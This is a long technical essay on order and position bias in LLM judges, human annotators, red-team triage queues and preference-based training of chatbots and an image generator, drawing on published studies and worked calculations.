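The loss in quality cannot exceed 0.05, however often the pick changes. If the eight candidates are almost identical, the pick changes most of the time, but the loss is close to zero. Order lowers quality most when several candidates are just under 0.05 worse than the best, because it can still lead the selector to choose one of them, and each such mistake loses nearly the full 0.05.

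This reassurance depends on the candidates being equally good, not just appearing so to the selector. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, a random tie-break yields an average quality of 0.74, as does always keeping the first answer if the order is random. Both average 0.16 below the best answer because the judge's scores don't distinguish it from the others, and a fairer tie-break wouldn't close that gap.

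Many answers with tied scores in that study did differ in quality. The judge's scores tied in 67% of comparisons, but the reference scores tied in only 16%. When the same judge compared tied answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and it agreed with the reference on 78.5% of the pairs where the reference scores differed.

Order effects can do much more harm when an answer is simply right or wrong. One question in the text-to-SQL study asks which of two people's posts is more popular. One query returns a person's name, another the title of a post, and a third the name along with a view count. All three look plausible and run without errors, but only the first correctly answers the question. If order decides among them, the user may get a wrong answer.

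Even when answers are equally good, their order can matter if the same source always comes first. One seller may get most of the recommendations, or one model may supply most of the selected answers, which matters more if a developer later trains on those answers.

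## Does the order of cases affect red-team triage?

The order of cases probably affects red-team triage, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Red-team triage means sorting the failures that adversarial testers find in an AI system by severity, to decide which ones people review and fix first. In similar work, such as labeling hateful tweets, case order seems to shift people's judgments by a few percentage points, and it can change a larger share of an LLM's verdicts. The biggest risk may be that reviewers with limited time never read the cases at the bottom of the list.

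### How a triage queue works

Human or automated testers try to make a model misbehave and record each success as a finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform whose findings contain the attacker's prompt, the model's response, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the model complied, and a severity class from "Info" to "Critical".

A program then sorts the findings. *CART* (2026), another red-teaming system, has an LLM judge rate each one and combines the ratings into a weighted average:

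risk = w₁ × severity + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × reproducibility + w₄ × 5 × confidence.

Blast radius is how far the harm could spread. The first three ratings run from 1 to 5, confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Cutoffs then give each finding a priority from P0, the most urgent, to P3.

Suppose finding A has ratings of 5, 2, 3 and 0.8, and finding B has 3, 4, 5 and 0.9, where the first rating is severity and the last is multiplied by 5 to match the scale of the others. With equal weights, A scores 3.5 and B about 4.1, so B comes first. If severity counts for 70% and the other ratings for 10% each, A scores 4.4 and B 3.45, so changing the weights alone reverses the order.

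The ratings are also uncertain. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

People then work down the list until they run out of time, checking that each failure is real and passing it on to be fixed. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that the bottleneck in handling software vulnerability reports is now deciding whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw.

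The order of cases can affect triage because reviewers may judge a case against the one they have just read, their attention or standards may change over a session, and they may stop before the end of the list.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same findings to reviewers in different orders and compare their severity ratings and the resulting fixes. No published study appears to have done this with red-team findings, safety reports or vulnerability reports, for either human or LLM reviewers.

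The closest studies did not vary the order of cases. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) changed the instructions for automated attacks, which changed the attacks and the harms they uncovered. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 people triaged warnings about vulnerable code with two explanation tools. Their average accuracy was 46% with one tool and 53% with the other, counting "unsure" as wrong. A task this difficult could leave plenty of room for order effects.

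*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) varied the mix of cases in a queue of security alerts. False alarms made up 50% of the alerts for one group of analysts and 86% for the other. The second group worked 40% more slowly, and its median precision (the share of alerts judged real that were real) was 47% lower.

But precision falls when real alerts become rarer. If analysts accept 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, their precision would drop from 80% to 39% between these two queues without them judging any alert differently. The precision result therefore doesn't show that a run of false alarms changes how people judge the next alert. Other labeling tasks provide better evidence on that.

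### Judging a case against the one before it

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's answer to one item helps predict the same worker's answer to the next. They used this regression, or its logistic version for two-way choices:

y_t = β₀ + β₁ y_(t−1) + β₂ g_t + noise.

Here y_t is the worker's answer to item t, and g_t is the expert answer. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ is zero. It is positive if answers move toward the previous one (assimilation) and negative if they move away from it, either because of contrast or because people expect random answers to alternate.

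In two tasks, workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer, while in a third, their scores moved toward the previous score. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, β₁ (the effect of the previous answer on the next) was −0.17 among those who were at least 60% accurate, so giving an answer cut the odds of giving it again by about 16%. When they judged which of two events came first, β₁ was −0.57, which cut the odds by about 43%. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was positive, at 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for those whose work the researchers rejected. Among the good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they needed time to settle on a standard.

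Either contrast or assimilation could cause a consistent error in a sorted red-team triage queue, though it isn't clear which would dominate. If the queue runs from most to least severe, nearly every case follows a slightly more severe one, so contrast would lower most ratings and assimilation would raise them. The ranking might not change, but cases could move across the cutoff for a fix.

The order of questions about a single case can also matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators were asked about hate speech and offensive language in each tweet on separate screens. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first, and in 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

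*Annotation Sensitivity* repeated the comparison with 3,000 tweets and found a much smaller gap, 29.6% against 28.2%. The paper reports a t statistic of 5.93 for this difference, but with about 9,000 labels in each condition, a simple calculation gives only about 2, even if every label is independent. Other annotators answered one question for their whole batch before starting the other. Each label was less common in the second pass, with hate speech falling from 33.5% to 31.8% and offensive language from 59.0% to 54.4%. A triage form that asks several questions about each finding could have a similar problem, but the original seven-point gap is probably a poor guide to its size.

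### Changes over a session

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the labels from those 3,000 tweets to see whether judgments change over a session. The team had randomly divided the tweets into batches of 50 and randomized the order within each batch. Each of 908 annotators worked through one batch, and 15 people labeled each tweet.

Annotators were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive the later it appeared in a batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be responsible, but they can't establish the cause from their data.

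The evidence for the decline is also weaker than it looks. All 15 annotators saw a batch in the same order, so each tweet had only one position. If milder tweets happened to land near the end, hate speech labels would become less frequent there even if nobody's judgment changed. The published standard errors appear to be calculated as if all 44,550 labels were independent, although the labels cover only 3,000 tweets. If the share of annotators who see hate speech varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 0.3, chance placement alone would typically produce a difference of almost two points between the first and last positions. The 2.8-point result is therefore quite uncertain, while the 4.5-point result is somewhat more convincing.

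A small average decline can also hide large changes in individual reviewers. One crowd worker in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the late batches where long runs of identical labels became more common.

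Red-team reviewers may also spend hours reading about abuse or self-harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distress could change which answers raters prefer. In the paper's model, if a share f of judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state shifts the probability of a given preference by δ, the overall probability shifts by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions won't remove it.

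These numbers are illustrative, because the paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan and reports no new rater data. The audit would look for drift within sessions and for simultaneous changes among raters working under the same conditions.

A triage team could measure drift in its judgments by hiding old findings among new ones. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats when two annotators judged whether uses of the phrase "rather than" were annoying. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. Since the repeated items are identical, a changed label can't reflect a difference in content. Some changes will be noise, but if most go in the same direction, the annotator's standard has probably moved.

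### LLMs that score several cases together

Developers who use an LLM to score findings can save money by putting many findings in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this kind of batch scoring with 2,000 social media comments. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated the harm in each comment, with 25 comments in each prompt. The researchers then sorted the same comments into new random batches.

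The new batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions about whether a comment was harmful. Renaming the comments' ID codes or rewording the instructions changed at most 6.5% of them. For four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters), new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions across this task and the grading of short student answers.

The models separated hateful comments from others about as well in batches as they did one at a time, but the number of comments they flagged could change a lot. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches. An accuracy check might not have caught this change. In a triage system, a similar drop could keep many findings from reaching a human reviewer.

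Both the neighboring texts and a model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Xie and Alanwar edited the models' answers partway through on the harm and grading tasks. Substituting verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and substituting the neighboring texts changed 9% to 26%.

Earlier verdicts can also affect a model that judges cases one after another in a conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models histories in which 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no". This shifted the probability of a "no" on the next item by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty, and the shift was about twice as large when the model was unsure of its answer. The direction of the shift is less certain, because Temkit describes a pull toward the earlier answers, but under the paper's formula the negative average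 score would mean a pull away from them.

A finding's place in a batch could affect its severity score too. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), Sonnet and Nova Pro scored texts far lower in a batch than alone, except for texts at the very front, while GPT-4o's scores changed little. Splitting a list into smaller batches created a new peak in scores at the start of each batch.

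Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous case a separate prompt. Reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions avoids most of the extra computation. Batching did much less harm on an easy task. When the models judged whether reviews of restaurants and other businesses deserved at least four stars, putting the reviews in new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

### Why reviewers need different orders

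Adding reviewers averages out their individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove an order effect if everyone reads the findings in the same order. Suppose reviewers rate any finding that follows a shocking one 0.4 points too low. If ten reviewers all use the same random order, the average rating for that finding will also be 0.4 points too low.

If each reviewer gets a separate random order, each ordinary finding follows a shocking one only 10% of the time. The average rating of every ordinary finding then falls by about 0.04 points, so the distortion is small and no longer favors one finding over another.

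In the translation ratings, averaging workers who saw the same order reduced the order effect but didn't remove it. Translations that followed a good one scored higher than those that followed a bad one, by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's ratings and 0.12 with the average of 15 workers. Mathur and colleagues don't expect this to matter much for ranking whole translation systems, because each system's outputs appeared in random places. The scores of individual translations remain biased, though, which matters for triage because it deals with individual cases.

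Agreement between reviewers may not reveal an order effect. In Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, 49 annotators rated the emotion in pictures of faces. They agreed slightly more when they all saw the same order (kappa 0.250) than when they saw five different orders (0.219). The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a shared order could well increase agreement by giving everyone the same bias.

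Giving each reviewer a different case order can't remove an influence that affects all reviewers regardless of order, such as distressing working conditions. A team can't fully shuffle a queue that contains emergencies, but it can shuffle cases within each priority level.

When an LLM reads cases in batches, changing the order within a batch isn't enough to remove the influence of the other cases, because each case keeps the same neighbors. When Xie and Alanwar had models judge every batch in nine orders and took a majority vote, more than half of the verdict changes between one set of batches and another remained. Even a majority vote over 15 different random batches disagreed with the verdict the model gave when it judged the case alone for 8% to 18% of cases. The batch verdict sometimes matched the human label more often than the single-case verdict did, so a disagreement doesn't always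 mean the batch verdict is wrong.

### Cases that nobody reads

A mistake in the initial sort can matter more than any of these shifts. *CT0* (2026) replayed almost 1.6 million security alerts, combined into about 47,000 groups, with enough review time for a quarter of the groups. One model's ranking placed only 6.0% of the groups linked to labeled attack events in the reviewed quarter. Ranking groups by alert count placed 42.4% there, and random selection would have placed about 25%.

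Ranking can also put the wrong cases at the top of the list. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who have time to review only the highest-ranked tweets. Averaged across languages, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful. The simulation also includes each tweet's engagement, on a logarithmic scale so that a few viral posts don't outrank more hateful ones with smaller audiences.

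Reviewers don't always take cases in the order displayed. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some Reddit moderators worked straight through their queue, while others re-sorted it or chose cases by their own judgment. A record of the displayed order therefore may not match the order in which people read the cases.

Position may matter even when reviewers are supposed to read everything. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that a file's place in a code review was associated with its likelihood of containing a bug that surfaced later. The association may not be causal, because the files were in alphabetical order and those near the end may also differ from the others in other ways.

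Adding rounds of review can also discard real problems. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), an LLM triaged reports of software vulnerabilities in up to three rounds. The full process rejected 645 findings that a simulated one-round or two-round process would have kept, and 70 of them strictly matched real vulnerabilities. The LLM could see the earlier reviews in each round, so an early mistake could have influenced later reviews. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about earlier scores that remain in a judge's prompt.

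Unread cases also cause problems if developers train a classifier on the review results. Suppose testers collect 1,000 findings, of which 200 are serious: 100 blunt jailbreaks and 100 cases of slow manipulation over many messages. The first scorer recognizes the jailbreaks but misses most of the manipulation. Reviewers have time for only the 250 highest-scored findings, which include 90 of the serious jailbreaks but only 10 of the manipulation cases.

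If the developers label unread findings harmless, 90 of the 100 manipulation cases will carry that label in the training data, and the classifier will learn to let them through. Leaving out the unread findings avoids those false labels, but the classifier still gets only 10 examples of serious manipulation, chosen because the first scorer rated them severe. Testing it on other reviewed cases would hide the weakness, since manipulation is rare there too. If the classifier then sorts the next queue, it will probably put manipulation near the bottom again.

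Reading a small random sample of the remaining 750 findings would help break this cycle. A sample of 50 would contain six or seven serious cases on average. Each sampled finding represents 15 of the 750, so the developers could estimate that reviewers had missed about 100 serious failures. The estimate would be rough, but it would show that the first scorer had missed a whole type of failure.

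## Do order effects reach the behavior of trained models?

Order effects can affect the behavior of trained models, but the harm depends on how the order is set. If the order is random, position bias mostly weakens the training signal, so a model learns less from the same number of comparisons. If one kind of answer usually appears in the favored position, training rewards that kind of answer. A model trained to compare answers can also develop a position bias. The most direct evidence comes from an image generator that improved more when researchers canceled out its judge's position bias.

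### What the trained model sees

The data used to train a chatbot usually labels answers "chosen" or "rejected" without recording the position in which each was shown. A reward model that scores one answer at a time doesn't receive the position either, so neither model can learn that the left answer is better.

Trained models can learn whatever the chosen answers have in common. If the order is random, the answers on the left have nothing else in common, so the mistakes of a labeler who leans toward the left favor no particular kind of answer. But if the answers on the left tend to be longer or to come from one model, the mistakes favor length or that model's style.

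An LLM judge, by contrast, reads both answers in one prompt, so it can learn to use the slot.

### Random order makes the labels less informative

When two answers are equally good and their order is random, position bias does no harm, because the label would have been random anyway. When one answer is better, the bias sometimes leads the judge to pick the worse one. The better answer still wins more than half of the time, so the labels favor it on average but understate the gap between the two.

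Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a similar result about annotators. They split each annotator's bias toward some feature of an answer into a shared average and a personal deviation from it. A trained model can absorb the average, which depends only on the answer, but not the deviations, which depend on who voted. The proof concerns annotators, but the same reasoning applies by analogy to slots. A slot assigned at random works much like a personal deviation. It helps any given kind of answer in half of the comparisons and hurts it in the other half, so there is no average effect for the model to absorb.

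An early project at Google faced this problem with LLM labelers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained chatbots on preferences from language models instead of people. They first asked three sizes of the PaLM 2 model to compare pairs of summaries in both orders:

| Labeler | Picks the same slot both times | Slot it favors in those cases | Implied first-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|
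| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, 94% of the time | 58% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% of the time | 41% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time | 23% |

The largest model favored the opposite slot from the other two, so switching from it to a cheaper labeler would have reversed the bias as well as changed its size.

Lee and colleagues averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders. If the labeler gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 65%. The reward model trains on that 65% rather than on a clear win for A. Averaging cancels most of the effect of position, so when the labeler can't choose between two summaries, the probability ends up near 50%.

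In human comparisons of summaries, the model trained on AI labels beat its starting point 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels did so 73% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Even PaLM 2 XS, which picked the same slot in both orders on more than half of the pairs, produced useful labels after averaging over the two orders. The model trained on those labels beat the starting point 68% of the time.

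This shows that a strongly biased labeler can still train a good model, but not how much the averaging helped, because the team reports no matching run with labels from a single order. The three-point gap between the largest and smallest labelers doesn't show this either, because the smaller labeler is also worse at judging summaries.

### When the longer answer usually comes first

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, each with a longer and a shorter one, and the longer answer comes first in 700 of them. The labelers have no preference about length, but they pick the answer in the first slot 62% of the time (b = 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry formula with a slot term). The longer answer wins about 436 of the 700 comparisons where it comes first and 113 of the 300 where it comes second, for a total of 549 out of 1,000.

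The record now shows a 55% preference for longer answers that no labeler has. A lean of 55 to 45 seems harmless, but training can magnify it. Many methods aim for the model that earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The ideal solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the trained model's, r is the reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward gives long answers an undeserved bonus c, training multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by e^(c/β), so even a small bonus changes the odds a lot when β is small.

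This table applies the formula to a model that begins by writing long and short answers equally often:

| Longer answer comes first | Longer answer wins | Long answers after training, β = 0.5 | Long answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 70% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 100% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but experiments confirm that it can magnify a bias in the labels. Ferrara and colleagues signed pairs of chatbot answers with first names that signal a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs. All of them were built to favor names coded as women's, and most also favored names coded as Black. The team then trained models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

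Before training, the models signed with each group of names about equally often. After training, a small Qwen model gave women's names a probability of 96% and names coded as Black a probability of 99%, and a larger Llama model did almost the same. The votes had been much less one-sided, with the favored side of the racial comparison winning about 67% of pairs that differed only in the name.

The team also used votes from real annotators. Answers at least 1.5 times as long as their rivals won about 73% of the time, and DPO lengthened the Qwen model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens. Some of that preference may have been justified, since longer answers are sometimes better.

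Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, won about as often as long answers, but the share of the Qwen model's answers that used it rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. A feature that wins comparisons therefore doesn't always become more common in the trained model, so the table above may overstate the effect of a slot imbalance on some features.

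None of these biases came from the order in which answers were shown. But DPO receives the same kind of record of chosen and rejected answers whether annotators prefer long answers or answers on the left side of the screen, so it cannot treat the two cases differently.

Developers could easily create such an imbalance by accident. For example, a program might always show a draft before its revision, which is often longer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If annotators also favored the second response, the labels somewhat overrated those models' style.

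### Judges that gain or lose a slot preference

A judge can learn a slot preference from training examples in which one slot holds the chosen answer more often. Some retrievers learned a similar shortcut, favoring whichever part of a document had held the answers during training. The most extreme training set for a judge would put every chosen answer in slot A, as RewardBench's standard loader does.

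A slot preference can also grow when no training example rewards it. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered prompts and scored its own answers from 0 to 5, with a written explanation for each score. It also acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two of its judgments of the same answer and picked the more accurate one. The researchers used these picks to choose which judgments to train the model on.

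To guard against position bias, the meta-judge compared each pair of judgments in both orders, and wins in the more successful slot counted for less. If the first slot won 70 of 100 verdicts, each of those wins counted for 0.3 points and each of the second slot's 30 wins counted for 0.7, so each slot received 21 points.

The bias grew anyway between the first two rounds of training:

| Reported positional bias | Judgments with the same score | Judgments with different scores | All |
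|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 47.79% | 41.12% | 43.92% |
| Iteration 2 | 87.75% | 56.18% | 68.11% |

The paper describes this as a growing preference for the first position, but the table's labels don't make clear whether the figures are the share of verdicts the first slot won or the share of pairs in which it won both times. The second reading fits better. When the scores differed in iteration 2, the judgment with the higher score won 97.68% of the time. If that percentage covers every verdict in both orders, the first slot can't have won more than about 52% of the verdicts for those pairs, which is less than the 56.18% in the table. If it covers only the pairs with a consistent winner, the two figures don't conflict.

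The choice of reading matters more for iteration 1, where 43.92% would mean either a slight lean toward the second slot or an already strong lean toward the first. For iteration 2, either reading means that the first slot won both times in at least three quarters of the pairs with equal scores.

The model's preference for the first slot was a side effect of training. The model trained on answers and on judgments of single answers, and the comparisons only determined which of these to use, so it didn't learn the preference by imitating biased verdicts. One possible cause is that the judgments became harder to tell apart. The scores clustered near the maximum, with the average rising from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, and position can more easily affect the outcome when two judgments are nearly identical.

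The two precautions couldn't restore the lost information. When the first slot wins in both orders, the two wins cancel, and the pair doesn't show which judgment is better. Most of the equal-score pairs canceled this way, which left few comparisons to train the judge.

According to the paper, position bias held back further improvement in the third round, but the chatbot's answers still got better. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, compared with 35.5% for a version without the meta-judge.

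A judge's position preference moved in the opposite direction in a project at Alibaba. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare two pieces of writing by writing a critique and then scoring each piece from 0 to 10. They used it as a reward model for creative writing.

The first training examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time. To remove this bias, the team showed Claude each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which it matched the known human preference in both. That left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, with the better piece first in exactly half of them. Yet the model trained on these examples favored the second piece, the opposite of Claude's bias, so balancing the order of training examples doesn't guarantee an unbiased judge.

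The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many critiques and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A critique earned +1 for scoring the better piece higher and −1 for scoring the worse piece higher. Each pair again appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked the same slot would be right half the time and earn nothing on average. It could only gain by attending to the content. During this stage, the first-slot share gradually moved to about 50%.

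The share still swung from one batch of examples to the next, so Jia and colleagues added a weighting. They multiplied the training signal for a correct verdict by a factor that depends on how often the other slot won in the same batch:

- correct verdict for the first slot: second-slot verdicts in the batch ÷ half the batch size
- correct verdict for the second slot: first-slot verdicts in the batch ÷ half the batch size

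If the model picks the first slot in 60 of 100 verdicts, correct verdicts for the first slot get a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and correct verdicts for the second get 60/50 = 1.2. The model therefore learns more from correct verdicts for the slot it currently picks less often. The weighting made the swings smaller, but the average moved to an even split even without it.

A reward model can pick the first and second responses equally often and still change many of its verdicts when their order is swapped. The finished reward model matched people's judgments on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two in-house writing tests, so its verdicts could have depended on order quite often.

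The outcomes most likely differed because the Alibaba model's comparisons could be checked against known preferences, with each answer appearing in both slots. The Llama meta-judge had no such check, so nothing in its training penalized it for favoring one slot, and its own verdicts selected the next round of training data. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two projects also used models of different sizes and compared different kinds of text.

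### Options listed in the user's question

A trained chatbot's input doesn't include the position of its answer in a comparison, but it does include the order of options in a user's question. For example, a user might ask whether to visit Lisbon, Porto or Faro. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that recommend the first city listed, training on those scores could teach a chatbot to recommend whichever option comes first.

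In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models prefer options in certain positions. They gave five reward models questions that listed four options, and had them score each option as the chatbot's answer. Each answer contained only one option. They then moved the correct option from A to D. In a second test, they listed the options in a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct one came first with accuracy when it came last.

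| Reward model | Spread across A to D, math questions | Spread across A to D, general knowledge | First-to-last gap in a sentence, math questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, strongly favored the last option, while the four newer models favored the first option over the last.

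The results depend a lot on the questions and the format. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, showed almost no position effect on general knowledge questions. But on math questions with the options written in a sentence, its accuracy differed by 24 points between the first and last positions.

These measurements show that the reward models are biased, but not that chatbots learn the bias from them. Fein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could pass the bias on to more capable models, but they did not train a chatbot to test this, which they list as a limitation. A chatbot would learn the bias only if its training prompts contained enough lists of options and the position bonus were large enough to matter alongside everything else the reward model scores. On a math question, a capable chatbot may find the right answer often enough for the bonus to make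 little difference. The bonus could matter more on a question like the one about the three cities, where several answers are equally good.

### An image generator trained with one order or both

The closest thing to a direct test of whether presentation order affects the final model used an image generator rather than a language model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards from Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge model that can read images. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, the judge compared them, and training made the generator more likely to produce images like those with above-average rewards. The team kept the judge and training recipe the same and changed only how they asked the judge and combined its answers.

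In the simplest pairwise version, the judge saw each pair of images once, always with the earlier-generated image in front. It picked the image in front 62.5% of the time. An image's reward was its share of wins, and the average reward fell steadily from 0.625 for the first of the eight images to 0.376 for the last. The judge's preference for the image in front explains this entire decline. The first image was in front in all seven of its comparisons and the last in none, so if the images were equally good, their expected rewards would be 0.625 and 0.375.

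The eight images came in no meaningful order, so the generator couldn't learn anything from this pattern, but its rewards were still partly wrong. Using one fixed order for the whole group typically shifted an image's reward by about 0.08. Randomizing the order of each pair would have reduced the typical shift to about 0.05, because an image would have come first in some of its comparisons and second in others.

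Two other versions showed each pair in both orders. One counted votes and treated a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The other, Swap-Pair, added the judge's log-odds from both orders, which cancels a constant bias toward the first slot. Suppose the judge favors image A by 1.5 when A is first and favors image B by 0.5 when B is first. Counting votes gives a tie, while under Swap-Pair A wins with a total of 1.0.

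The team also tried showing the judge all eight images at once, either in a single order or in eight rotated orders whose results they averaged. To measure progress, they used HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts which images people prefer, and counted how often it favored the trained generator's image over the original generator's:

| How the judge compared the images | Win rate after 200 steps | Win rate after 600 steps |
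|---|---|---|
| All eight at once, one order | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| All eight at once, average of eight orders | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Pairs, one order | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Pairs, votes from both orders | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Pairs, summed log-odds from both orders (Swap-Pair) | 66.4% | 74.3% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating order. Averaging over eight orders raised the win rate by about 7 points, and the single-order version had still not caught up after three times as many steps. In a pilot run with a single order, images in the last two of the eight slots won 59% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Slot position accounted for about 29% of the variation in the reward used to train the generator.

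With pairs, the benefit of a second order depended on how the team used it. Counting votes from both orders added only 0.6 points after 200 steps, too little to distinguish from chance. The gain was probably small because this method discards every pair on which the verdicts disagree. In a separate set of highly rated images, the same judge picked the first slot twice in 45% of pairs, and all of those became ties. Swap-Pair still finds a winner in most such cases. In a larger set of training runs, it beat the single-order version by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.4).

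Swap-Pair uses twice as many judge queries as the single-order version, so some of its gain may come from a second reading of each pair rather than from removing the slot preference. The extra computing time doesn't explain the gain, because the single-order version still trailed when Chang and colleagues trained it for as many GPU-hours. Human raters also preferred Swap-Pair's images to those of the single-order version, though only by 54.6% to 45.4%.

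The generator improved even with the most order-sensitive reward. Its win rate was 55%, compared with the 50% an untrained copy would get, so when the order was unrelated to the content, order bias slowed learning but didn't reverse it. The experiment doesn't cover the more worrying case, in which one kind of image gets the favored slot.

### The missing chatbot experiment

None of these studies trained the same chatbot on sets of labels that differed only in presentation order and then compared the results. Lee and colleagues nearly had the data to do this, because their labelers judged every pair of summaries in both orders.

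A team could build four training sets from such verdicts without collecting new labels. The first would average the verdicts from both orders, and the second would use the verdict from one randomly chosen order for each pair. The other two would use the verdict given when the longer answer came first, one for 70% of the pairs and the other for all of them. The answers, the labeler and the training recipe would stay the same. If order affects verdicts as the calculations above suggest, random order should produce a slightly weaker chatbot than averaging, with answers of about the same length. Putting the longer answer first should make the chatbot's answers longer with a labeler that favors the first slot, like PaLM 2 L, and shorter with one that favors the second, like PaLM 2 XS.

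## What do random order, swapping and counterbalancing remove?

Random order, swapping and counterbalancing remove the advantage a model gets from appearing in the favored slot more often than its rivals. They don't recover the information lost to position bias, so close contests need more votes or end in ties. They also don't correct mistakes that the judge makes in both orders.

### What random order leaves behind

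Order randomization means drawing the order of each comparison by chance and showing it once. Suppose model X leads model Y by Δ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and appearing first adds b. X comes first about half of the time, so its average chance of winning is

P(X wins) = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

If Δ is zero, the two terms add up to 1 and each model wins half of the comparisons. If Δ is positive, X wins more than half of them however large b is. Random order therefore keeps the better model ahead but shrinks its lead.

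If b = 1.8, the first slot gets about 86% of the votes between equal models, as in Copilot Arena. If X would win 62% of its comparisons when voters ignore position (Δ = 0.49), then with this bias it wins 91% when it comes first and 21% when it comes second, for an average of 56%. An 80% chance of detecting X's lead at the 5% significance level requires about 135 votes if the win rate is 62%, but about 540 if it is 56%.

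When two models are nearly equal, a small lead Δ raises the better model's average win rate above 50% by q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the first slot's share of the votes between equal models. With unbiased votes, the increase is 0.25Δ. With q = 86%, it is only 0.12Δ, so the lead appears at about half its real size. Detecting it then takes about 4.3 times as many votes, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the apparent lead.

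Recording which answer appeared in which slot lets an analyst recover some of the precision lost to position bias. If the analyst ignores the slots, each vote has a variance of 0.25, the same as a fair coin toss. Modeling the first slot's advantage reduces the unexplained variance to 0.12, so the analyst needs only about 2.1 times as many votes as with unbiased voters.

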